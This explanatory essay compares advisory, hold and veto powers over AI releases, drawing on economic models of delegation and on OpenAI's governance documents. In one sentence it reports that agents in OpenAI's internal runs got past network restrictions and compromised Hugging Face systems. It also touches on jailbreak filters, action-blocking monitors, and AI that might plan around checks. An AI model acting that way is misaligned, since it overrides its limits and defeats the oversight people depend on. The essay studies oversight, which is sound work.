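# Advisory and veto power in the oversight of AI systems

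## What it means to advise, to hold and to veto

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system can do and acting on the results. The companies that build these systems assign the checking to boards, review meetings, people hired to attack the system, individual employees and, increasingly, other programs. Some of these overseers have advisory authority, which means they may examine and recommend while someone else decides. Others have a veto, which is the right to stop an action the decision-maker wants to take.

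Suppose two testers at different companies find the same fault in a chatbot a week before launch: with enough coaxing, it explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. One tester sends a report to the head of product, who can fix the fault, delay the launch, or launch on Tuesday as planned. The other works at a company that can't release a model without her signature, and she doesn't sign. If no one does anything more, only the first company's chatbot will launch.

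US federal regulations require each drug manufacturer to have a unit with authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished products (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). In the European Union, the medicines rules in EudraLex (2015) require an expert called a Qualified Person to certify every batch before it goes on sale. AI has few comparable veto powers, at least for outsiders. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They argue for changing that, and three of the four have an interest in the matter because they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

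Whether a veto is worth having in a given company depends on the heed rate, which is the share of warnings the decision-maker acts on, and on how much the company loses when a launch is blocked. If the heed rate is close to 100 percent, a veto adds little to advisory power. The loss from blocking matters because anyone who can stop a dangerous launch can also stop a harmless one.

### From a warning to a veto

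The weakest power is the power only to warn. The burden of acting is all on the tester, because the launch goes ahead unless she gets her warning read, believed and acted on. Advisers do have some leverage outside the rules. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists going public and resigning among the ways a board can put pressure on a company. Resigning sends a strong warning, but a board member can do it only once. The paper describes how nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022, after the Taser maker announced a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board.

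A warning is harder to ignore when the recipient has to answer it in writing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, cannot order anyone to change a rule. But under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each of its safety recommendations within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation and give reasons for any refusal, and the Board must make the exchange public. A department order, DOT (2026), shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Refusing therefore takes some work and leaves a written record for whoever investigates the next accident, but a recommendation doesn't halt anything while the department decides.

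A hold is a stop that takes effect as soon as someone raises a warning and lasts until a named person or a test clears it. The default is to stay stopped, so whoever wants to continue has to make the case, rather than the person who raised the warning. On American offshore oil rigs, for example, the rules in the eCFR let anyone on the facility stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and those who receive the order must obey at once. Work resumes only when the one person with ultimate authority there decides that the danger has passed, and that decision is recorded in writing.

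*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), describes how a hold could work in a laboratory. Any staff member could trigger a first halt, and training would resume only after the technical team had argued to a board that it was safe. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, so part of the burden of justification would move back over time to whoever wants the halt to last.

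The next arrangement is a block that a senior person can override. An override is a decision to go ahead despite a warning or a block, made by someone entitled to do so. The product team cannot proceed until it persuades that person to take responsibility. The terms determine how hard this is. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract could let a company's directors overrule its ethics board only if they reach the same voting majority as the board did, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the name and reasons of whoever overrides. Without such terms, an override may take only a phone call, which makes the block little more than a warning to someone senior.

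The strongest power is a veto that nobody inside the company can override. The developers must then change the model, convince the veto holder, or turn to a court or legislature. This power is hard to create within a company, because a chief executive who cannot overrule a reviewer may still be able to dismiss her. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the holder to sit outside the chief executive's reporting line and be paid from a pooled fund. Schuett and colleagues doubt that a body inside a company can make legally binding decisions at all. An outside board can do so by contract, but a company that defies it faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. When they wrote, in 2023, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram. Europe's Qualified Person has stronger legal authority, because the law makes the sale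 depend on the certificate.

Vetoes also differ in whether work needs the overseer's approval to proceed or proceeds unless the overseer objects. In the rocket-launch poll that Rosenbacke and colleagues take as a model, the controller asks every station in turn, each must answer, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On the oil rig, work continues until somebody objects. When reviewers are overworked, work they haven't checked is delayed if it needs their approval, but goes ahead if they only have a right to object.

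### Five layers of oversight

A safety board is a standing group that reviews a company's policies and its largest decisions. Most such boards advise the company, and their meetings are months apart. Schuett and colleagues report that Google's short-lived external AI council planned four meetings a year and that Axon's board had two official ones.

A release review determines whether a company may deploy a model, and on what conditions. The reviewers look at test results and planned safeguards, usually over the weeks before a launch. In many companies, they make a recommendation and executives decide. There are options besides approving or refusing a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release and hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers, among the possible strategies.

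A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system to find its faults before others do. It typically has days or weeks to work, and it produces a report. Whether anyone must act on the report depends on the release review.

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, or may reject, individual outputs or actions, often within seconds. This is a real veto, though over small things. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" often enough stop looking closely at what they approve.

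An automated monitor is a program that watches a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and can raise an alert or block them. Filters that screen a request before the model begins to answer typically have less than 50 milliseconds to do so, according to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026). *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that one simple filter took a median of 41 milliseconds, but more than 325 for about one request in a hundred. Automated monitors often have the power to block, though there is sometimes a way around the block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each step before the agent takes it and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If the agent keeps trying, the user eventually gets a prompt and can decide, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

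Slow layers of oversight, such as boards, mostly advise, while fast ones, such as filters, mostly block. This is probably partly because wrongly blocking something does more damage at the slow layers. A filter that wrongly stops a request annoys one user, but a board that wrongly stops a release can lose a company months of sales.

### Four distinctions

A person can have formal authority, the written right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a boss who may overrule her subordinate but must spend effort to find out whether his proposal is any good. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*. If she doesn't, but the subordinate is informed (probability *e*), she approves his proposal because she might pick something worse herself. He therefore has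 real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss manages to inform herself one time in five and the subordinate nine times in ten, he in effect settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of the decisions. Overload and urgency, both common before a launch, increase his share.

A safety board that sees only the developers' own summary of the tests is in much the same position as that boss. But Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project leaves the boss better off, on average, than doing nothing. A reviewer who suspects that an AI system could do enormous harm cannot assume that, and if she has no way to check, refusal may be her best choice. An ill-informed reviewer may therefore approve everything or refuse everything, depending on what she fears.

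Overseers also make two kinds of error. A false alarm flags something harmless, and a miss lets something harmful through. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. One filter missed 39 percent of the attacks. Another caught 95.2 percent of them but also flagged 64.5 percent of the harmless prompts. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, the stricter filter would flag about 95 of them and nearly 6,400 harmless requests. If it can only warn, somebody has to read about 6,500 alerts and will probably give up. If it blocks, thousands of people go without an answer, and many of them may have had good reason to ask. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that a filter not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained alarming words. Formal models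 weigh errors like these against the heed rate.

Some powers work before an act, and others reverse it afterwards. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decision about a post. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it cannot undo what users did with the model in the meantime. Once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people have copies and it cannot recall them all. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over decisions of that sort exists only if someone can step in beforehand. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* builds the same idea into its voting rules, with a simple majority for lower-risk, reversible decisions and a supermajority for those the project might be unable to take back.

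Finally, a power covers some acts and not others: training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety rules, quotes one framework that requires the company to restrict deployment if its deployment safeguards fall short, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if its security falls short. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. Harm can begin with internal use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over public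 release would not have stopped them, because the runs were internal.

### A veto that nobody has used

If a board has held a veto for three years and never used it, that record alone doesn't show whether the veto is effective. The developers may know what the board would refuse and fix it before they ask for approval, so the veto affects their work without being used. Or the board may lack the information, independence or nerve to refuse anything, and the developers may know that too.

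Rosenbacke and colleagues lean towards the sceptical reading. They write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Their example is Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over the bank, had voiced concerns for years and had used many of its lesser powers, but never the strongest. Their own account of bank supervision, though, gives some support to the other reading, that a power can have considerable effect even if it is rarely used. Supervisors, they write, use the lower steps a thousand times for every use of the top one, and a bank takes a warning seriously because it believes that an order could follow.

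Frequent stops are no easier to interpret than rare ones, since they may come from alert reviewers or from careless builders. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. It would also help to run a drill in which someone submits a model that should fail and an independent observer watches what the board does.

### Why direct comparisons are rare

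The cleanest test would be to let the same overseers only warn in a random half of their cases and veto in the other half, then compare what got through and what was lost by blocking. This is hardly possible for releases of large models, because there are few of them and a company usually has one arrangement at a time. Companies that grant a veto probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as how seriously they already take safety. When an overseer blocks a release, nobody finds out what harm it would have done.

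In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving research institutions a formal power to halt military uses of AI work. They acknowledge that researchers still need to document and analyse real veto decisions. Their toy model scores how enforceable responsibility is in a chain of *n* people or bodies as α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, where α is the chance that each one coordinates with the rest. With six of them and α at 0.95, the score is about 0.13. The model sets the score to 1 by assumption for a chain with a veto, so it cannot replace the study of real decisions.

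The existing evidence is more indirect. Formal models can show when a veto would do better than a warning, if their assumptions hold. Companies' governing documents show who has formal authority, and reports on particular launches sometimes show who had it in practice. Experiments come closest to the ideal test, but they mostly use small tasks with low stakes. Data from deployed systems cover far more decisions, but these concern single outputs and actions, where a mistake is usually less serious than a mistake about a release.

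Medicine, drug approval, content moderation and shareholder votes offer longer records than AI development, with many more decisions to count. They are imperfect guides because an AI system, unlike a drug, may change its behaviour when a regulator examines it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who collect fifty older mechanisms for saying no, warn that frontier AI strains every one of them in some way because it moves faster, crosses borders, may cause irreversible harm, and may be able to read the check and plan around it.

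## What models of advice and veto predict

Most formal models of advice and approval come from economics and usually describe a boss and a subordinate, or a chief executive and a board. A developer and a reviewer of AI systems are in a similar position because one knows more, one decides, and they want somewhat different things. The models predict how each will behave when the overseer has more or less power. This section begins with a calculation that ignores these changes in behaviour, then considers how the models would alter it.

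### A worked comparison

Suppose companies submit 1,000 AI releases for review, and 2 percent of them would do serious harm. The overseer flags 80 percent of the harmful releases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, so she raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones. Stopping a harmless release costs 10 million dollars in delay. Stopping a harmful one saves *H* million dollars, which is the harm it would have done minus the cost of delaying it.

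Let *p* be the chance of harm, *s* the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *D* the delay cost. If the overseer has a veto, every alarm stops a release, and the average value of her review per release is

*psH* − (1 − *p*)*fD*.

If she can only warn, the decision-maker acts on a share *h*<sub>1</sub> of her true alarms and a share *h*<sub>0</sub> of her false ones, and the value is

*psh*<sub>1</sub>*H* − (1 − *p*)*fh*<sub>0</sub>*D*.

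Suppose he heeds 60 percent of the true alarms and 30 percent of the false ones. These rates are invented, like the other numbers, though real rates are on record for drug regulators and shareholder votes. The table gives the results in millions of dollars per release reviewed.

| Saving from each harmful release stopped (*H*) | Veto | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.66 | −0.10 |
| 50 | −0.18 | 0.19 |
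| 200 | 2.22 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 15.02 | 9.31 |

The veto does better once *H* exceeds about 107. At 1,000 its advantage is large, because the decision-maker ignores four in ten true warnings and each mistake is very expensive. Between about 31 and 107, the warning does better. Below 31, a company would do best with no review of this kind, since false alarms cost more than true ones save. When *H* is 20, both powers lose money, but the warning loses less because the decision-maker ignores most of the false alarms.

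The threshold of 107 depends heavily on how well the decision-maker tells true alarms from false ones. If he heeded 95 percent of the true ones and still only 30 percent of the false ones, a veto would not be better than a warning until *H* reached about 858. If he couldn't tell them apart at all, the threshold would fall to about 61, which is also where a veto starts to be worth having, so a warning is the best arrangement only if the person who receives it has some ability to tell true alarms from false ones.

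All of this assumes that *s*, *f* and the heed rates are independent of each other and of the overseer's power. Economists have given reasons to doubt this.

### Why decision-makers discount warnings

A sensible manager might ignore a true warning if he knows that the person giving it is more cautious than he is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an expert who knows something the decision-maker doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. She can claim anything without penalty, he can't check, and each understands the other's motives. They showed that he can then learn from her report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more similar their preferences, the more informative her report can be.

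Suppose a fault's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager wants a delay equal to the severity, and the tester wants one that is 0.1 longer. If he believed exact figures, she would add 0.1 to each. He would learn to subtract it, and she would then exaggerate further. The most informative report he can believe is whether the severity is below or above 0.3. He responds with the midpoint of the reported range, a delay of 0.15 or 0.65. If she finds a fault of exactly 0.3, she wants a delay of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by misreporting. But if she finds a fault of 0.95, she can't get a delay longer than 0.65, because she would report a fault of 0.4 the same way. If she wanted delays at least 0.25 longer than he did, the manager could learn nothing from her reports.

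These results assume that the manager can't check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such "cheap talk" with an older approach, begun by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, in which an expert may withhold evidence but can't fake it. When a tester hands over a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, she is providing evidence of that kind, because anyone can run the prompt. Her estimate of how many people would misuse it is closer to cheap talk. A manager may therefore accept that the fault exists but discount her view of how much it matters.

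If advice loses so much information, the manager might do better to let the tester decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, a manager who lets the tester set the delay always gets one that is 0.1 longer than he wants, a squared error of 0.01. If he relies on her advice, the average squared error is about 0.031, because he has to guess within wide ranges. Delegation remains better for him until she wants delays about 0.29 longer than he does, by which point her advice is already useless.

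Dessein finds that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In AI oversight, the decision-maker would be a board that delegates to developers who know more about the model than the board does. The veto probably hurts the board because developers who expect a possible refusal propose what the board will accept, even when they know that another option would suit both sides better.

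Many people who want vetoes over AI releases would answer that the conflict is extreme, since the developer earns the revenue and the public bears much of the harm. The result also depends on the details of the model. In Marino's (2007) model, from *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, delegation does not always beat a veto.

Dessein's comparison also concerns decisions that can take any value along a scale, whereas a release decision is often a yes or a no. For yes-or-no decisions, *Accept or Reject* gives conditions under which an uninformed decision-maker who asks for a recommendation gets the same outcome as one who delegates. The agent recommends the projects with good prospects and also some doubtful ones, but not so many that the decision-maker would do better to reject them all. The stronger the agent's bias, the more bad projects are accepted.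 Under those conditions, a board that knows only the developers' recommendation would have formal but not real authority.

Passing advice through a third person can make it more useful. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears from a biased junior official through a senior one whose bias runs the other way. The senior official blurs the junior's reports, which gives the junior less reason to distort them. For some levels of disagreement, the minister does better with this filtered advice than by delegating. Similarly, a chief executive might learn more from a cautious tester's report if it passed through a product manager eager to launch, though the product manager's bias would have to be about the right size.

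### How authority affects the search for faults

How often an overseer detects problems depends partly on how hard she looks. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, a subordinate puts less effort into informing himself when his boss is more likely to overrule him. Similarly, a tester has less reason to keep searching for problems if the chief executive often sets aside her findings.

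Suppose the burden of the tester's effort rises with the square of that effort, and her chance of becoming informed is 0.9 × (1 − *E*), where *E* is again the boss's chance. If the boss is informed 20 percent of the time, the tester is informed 72 percent of the time. If the boss studies harder and is informed 50 percent of the time, the tester's chance falls to 45 percent. The chance that at least one of them knows the facts then falls from about 78 percent to 73 percent. Aghion and Tirole show that transferring the formal right to decide to the subordinate makes the subordinate search harder for information and the boss search less. On this account, a veto would raise *s*.

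By the same logic, a veto holder might discourage developers from looking for good ideas, but Aghion and Tirole limit that worry to cases where nobody knows in advance which project is best. They note that more checking improves the agent's behavior when both sides know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. Skipping a required safety test is similar to misconduct, so stricter review should reduce it. Looking for a new way to make a model safe is more like searching for a good project, so constant overruling could discourage it.

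They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the agent may act without prior approval and the boss can reverse the action afterwards, but at a large loss to herself. She therefore does so only when she would lose a lot by letting it stand. The agent's initiative and the boss's control both fall between their levels under full delegation and under prior approval. Publishing the reasons for each override of a safety team, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, could have a similar effect.

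An overseer who puts in more effort may still look for the wrong things. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert chooses what to learn about. If he will make the decision himself, he finds out which option he prefers and chooses it. If he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount information that serves only the expert's interests. Under some conditions, this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both, and advice then works better than delegation.

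A safety researcher who has to persuade a chief executive might therefore learn what a fault would cost in lawsuits and lost customers, as well as how dangerous it is. The executive should then heed her advice more often. But it could also draw her away from harms to people outside the company, which a chief executive has least reason to ask about. Deimen and Szalay judge the arrangements by how well they serve the two people in the model, both of whom may overlook everyone else.

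### What developers tell a strict overseer

An overseer also depends on what developers choose to show her. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) modelled a chief executive whose board both advises and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also use the information to monitor him more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so he has more reason to withhold information from it. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be best. A developer who notices something odd in a model's test results might likewise tell an adviser but not someone who could cancel the launch.

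Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a subordinate can share facts that make it easier for his boss to inform herself before either of them investigates the options. If she becomes informed, she picks her own favourite, which gives him on average a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite with probability *e*, his chance of finding it. He gains from telling her only if β is greater than *e*. If β is 0.4 and *e* is 0.7, for example, he is better off keeping quiet. When their interests are close and sharing takes some effort, he may tell a boss more than he would tell someone without authority over him.

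Acting on warnings from inside a project can weaken the incentive to work hard on it, even when the warnings are honest. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied an agent who learns early whether a project is likely to succeed. His principal can obtain this information at no extra cost only if she never uses it to change the project's outcome. If she intervenes, the outcome depends less on his earlier work, so a reward for success gives him less reason to work hard. An AI company that wants engineers to report bad signs early, and also wants to cancel projects because of those reports, will probably have to offer higher rewards or accept weaker effort.

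Developers can also decide when to involve the overseer. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without modelling it fully, that an agent whose project the boss would dislike may submit it late so that she has less time to check it before the opportunity passes. A late proposal could therefore be a sign of trouble and may deserve more attention. Developers could use the same tactic in release reviews if they can hand over the test results just before a planned launch.

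The worked comparison shows how much silence would cancel the advantage of a veto. If an adviser detects 80 percent of harmful releases, the veto loses its advantage when the veto holder's detection rate falls below about 51 percent with *H* at 1,000, or to 65 percent with *H* at 200. More false alarms could have the same effect, if a veto holder becomes nervous about being blamed for any disaster she let through. The veto loses its advantage if *f* rises from 10 percent to about 16 percent with *H* at 200, or to about 68 percent with *H* at 1,000.

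These models apply mainly to overseers who depend on what developers volunteer. An overseer who can run her own tests and read the training records loses less when developers keep quiet, so it makes sense to pair a veto with a right of access to information. Companies can also separate advising from deciding. Adams and Ferreira used their model to compare single boards with two-board systems. If one group of experts only advised developers and another decided on releases, developers could be open with the advisers, provided they trusted them not to pass everything on to the second group.

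### When the power to intervene weakens advice

The overseer may have private information that she wants developers to believe. *Words Speak Louder Without Actions* (Levit 2019) models a principal who privately knows how good a firm's prospects are and an agent who tends to invest too much. She tells him about the prospects, he chooses the size of the project, and she can then cut it back at some cost to herself. Even without that power, she has a reason to understate the prospects to counter his bias. Levit finds that the power to intervene can make her messages less informative.

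The agent does this by asking for more than he wants. Suppose a developer would like a chatbot to reach 60 million users and the overseer would prefer 40 million. Because cutting is difficult, she removes only half of any excess over 40 million. If the developer plans for 60 million, he gets 50 million, so he plans for 80 million and gets 60 million. The overseer expects him to inflate his plan, so she has even more reason to exaggerate the danger, and he believes her less. In Levit's model, the damage to communication is greatest when intervention is easy or the conflict is severe, and it can outweigh the benefit of being able to intervene.

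*Governing Through Communication and Intervention*, an earlier working paper (Levit 2014), models a principal who intervenes if the agent ignores her recommendation. In that model, the power to intervene improves communication if and only if the agent loses a lot from intervention relative to what the principal loses. This model is probably the better guide to a full veto over a launch. A cancelled launch can cost a developer months of revenue and an outside overseer very little, and a developer can inflate a target for users but not a simple request to launch. The 2019 model fits negotiations over the size of a release better.

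### Bargaining with a veto holder

Most vetoes leave room for negotiation before anyone refuses. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) places the options on a line. The status quo, which continues if the veto holder refuses, is at 0, and the proposer's favourite outcome is at 1. The veto holder also has a favourite point, *v*, which the proposer doesn't know. For an AI model, 0 might mean no release, 1 immediate access for everyone, and the points between them access for a growing number of approved customers.

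If the developer knew *v*, as in the case Romer and Rosenthal analysed in 1978, the veto would help the reviewer surprisingly little. A reviewer whose favourite is 0.4 is as happy with 0.8 as with 0, because both are 0.4 away. The developer can therefore propose 0.8, and she has no reason to refuse. If her favourite is 0.5 or more, he can propose 1 and get everything he wants.

She does better when the developer is uncertain about *v*. Suppose he thinks *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If he offers only a full release, she refuses half the time. If he instead lets her choose any option from 0 to 1, she picks her favourite and never needs to refuse. Kartik and colleagues call this full delegation. They prove that it is the developer's best strategy if higher values of *v* are no more likely than lower ones, or if he dislikes risk enough. This is another way a veto can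 be effective without being used.

At the other extreme, the proposer offers only his own favourite. This can be his best choice if he thinks the veto holder's views are probably close to his and he cares only about the average outcome. Between the extremes, he offers a range from some minimum up to 1. The more he believes the veto holder agrees with him, the higher he sets the minimum and the less choice she gets. Models in which a boss delegates to use a subordinate's expertise often predict the opposite, that a subordinate gets more freedom when her aims are closer to the boss's. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the proposer offers options besides his favourite only because he fears a veto.

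Developers would therefore bring options to a reviewer they think might refuse and a finished plan to one they expect to agree. Under the model, publishing exact limits in advance could also have a drawback, because developers who know precisely how much risk a board will tolerate can propose a release just inside the limit. But publishing the limits also lets outsiders check whether the board applied them.

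In this model, the veto holder has private information only about her own preferences. The proposer wants the same outcome whatever *v* is, so nothing she knows could persuade him that a release is dangerous. The model therefore fits a dispute over how much risk is acceptable better than a case where a reviewer has found a fault the developers missed.

### Several gates in a row

Several overseers may each have the power to stop a release. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with what they called polyarchies, in which any one of several units can approve it. Reviewers in both make mistakes. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects, because every level would have to approve them by mistake, but it also rejects more good ones.

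Wrongful rejections add up quickly when a release must pass several gates. If each of five independent gates wrongly stops 10 percent of good releases, only 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent, pass all five. The gates together stop about 41 percent, although each looks fairly accurate on its own.

Adding gates can still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied how many reviewers an organisation should have, and how many members of a committee should have to agree, given both kinds of error and the cost of reviewing. The next table applies their question to the worked comparison, with *H* at 1,000. In the table, every reviewer detects 80 percent of harmful releases and flags 10 percent of good ones, reviewing is free, and the loss from a stopped release is the same however many reviewers object.

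| Arrangement | Good releases stopped | Harmful releases stopped | Value per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 10% | 80% | 15.0 |
| Two gates | 19% | 96% | 17.3 |
| Three gates | 27% | 99.2% | 17.2 |
| Five gates | 41% | 99.97% | 16.0 |
| Committee in which three of five must object | 0.9% | 94.2% | 18.8 |

Two gates work best in this example. A fifth gate would have so few harmful releases left to catch that it is worth adding only if *H* exceeds about 25,000, which is 2,500 times the loss from a delay. The same five reviewers do better as a committee than with separate vetoes, because a single mistaken objection no longer stops a good release. But the committee misses nearly 6 percent of harmful releases, so five separate vetoes would be better if *H* were a few times larger than 1,000.

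These figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for AI releases. A safety team, an advisory group and a board may all read the same test report. If every reviewer made the same mistakes, five gates would perform like one, stopping 10 percent of good releases and missing 20 percent of harmful ones. To get much benefit from another gate, a company would need to give the new reviewer different evidence or methods.

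Aghion and Tirole add that people who share authority react to one another. When several bosses with different aims each hold a veto, a refusal may become more likely. Each boss may also investigate more, since none can rely on the others' recommendations. If the bosses decide more collegially, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

### Who gets the job

A company may choose a different person for a job if the job comes with a veto. In January 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, proposed letting two people veto the development and deployment of OpenAI's models. They were the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The post argued that the company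 should not go ahead if either official saw an unacceptably high chance of catastrophe, even if the chief executive thought the model was safe. Zvi Mowshowitz had already worried in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the structure had no veto points.

A reader of the post replied that adding a veto to a job changes who gets it, so the proposal should have compared one person with a veto to a different person without one. The company might accept a deep and independent critic as an adviser but want somebody more agreeable if that person could stop a launch. Without a veto, the critic would have to persuade people, but she would at least spot the problems, whereas somebody who didn't see them would have no reason to use a veto.

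The worked comparison shows roughly how agreeable the veto holder would have to be for the objection to hold. With *H* at 1,000, the critic's warnings are worth 9.3 per release. To match that, the veto holder has to detect about 51 percent of harmful releases if she raises false alarms as often as the critic does, or about 47 percent if she raises none. If she detected only 30 percent, with the critic's rate of false alarms, she would be worth 5.0. The objection is therefore correct if the veto leads the company to replace a good critic with a poor one, but a small loss of skill wouldn't be enough.

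The main reply is that persuasion tends to fail when commercial pressure is high. The original post mentioned competitive pressure but deliberately left it aside. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and the chief executive now heeds only 20 percent of true warnings and 10 percent of false ones. The critic's advice is then worth 3.1, which a veto holder can match by detecting just over 20 percent of harmful releases. Under such pressure, even a critic who is right about every fault she reports may prevent very little harm.

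Commercial pressure also affects appointments, however, since a chief executive who expects to ignore a critic has good reason to give the veto to somebody who won't use it. But in the model of *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, powerful chief executives who nominate their own directors may want a board that monitors them more than shareholders would choose. The risk of a compliant appointment is greatest when the chief executive can both choose and dismiss the veto holder. If an outside body appoints her, he can't pick somebody agreeable, but his developers may tell her less than they would tell a colleague.

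## Who can stop a release, according to the labs' own documents

OpenAI divides power over its releases between a group chosen by the company's leadership and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI on the same points, so readers can compare the company's policy with terms it cannot change alone. All these documents are evidence only of formal authority.

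### From a test result to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it would create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

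Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or whether more evidence is needed, such as tests by outside experts. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more evaluation, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. Under OpenAI's framework, it should try to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

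The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may reject the advice. It may also decide without the SAG's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". The SAG therefore cannot veto a release, or even delay one while it waits for a test result.

Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says the aim is to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but a member who has objected to several launches can serve another term only if the leaders she opposed reappoint her.

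The SAG itself approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. These powers are useful because a model outside the framework needs neither report. But the SAG only advises on the launch itself. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, describes what the group sends to leadership as "guidance".

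OpenAI's board oversees the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. On their own, these powers let the directors step in but don't require OpenAI to wait for them before a launch.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and left the original nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object after OpenAI made certain commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval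 right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the power to halt in almost the same words and calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues".

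Both states specify that the committee may halt a release even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. This power goes well beyond checking that staff have followed the rules, because the committee can block a model that falls below every threshold but behaves in an alarming way nobody foresaw when writing them.

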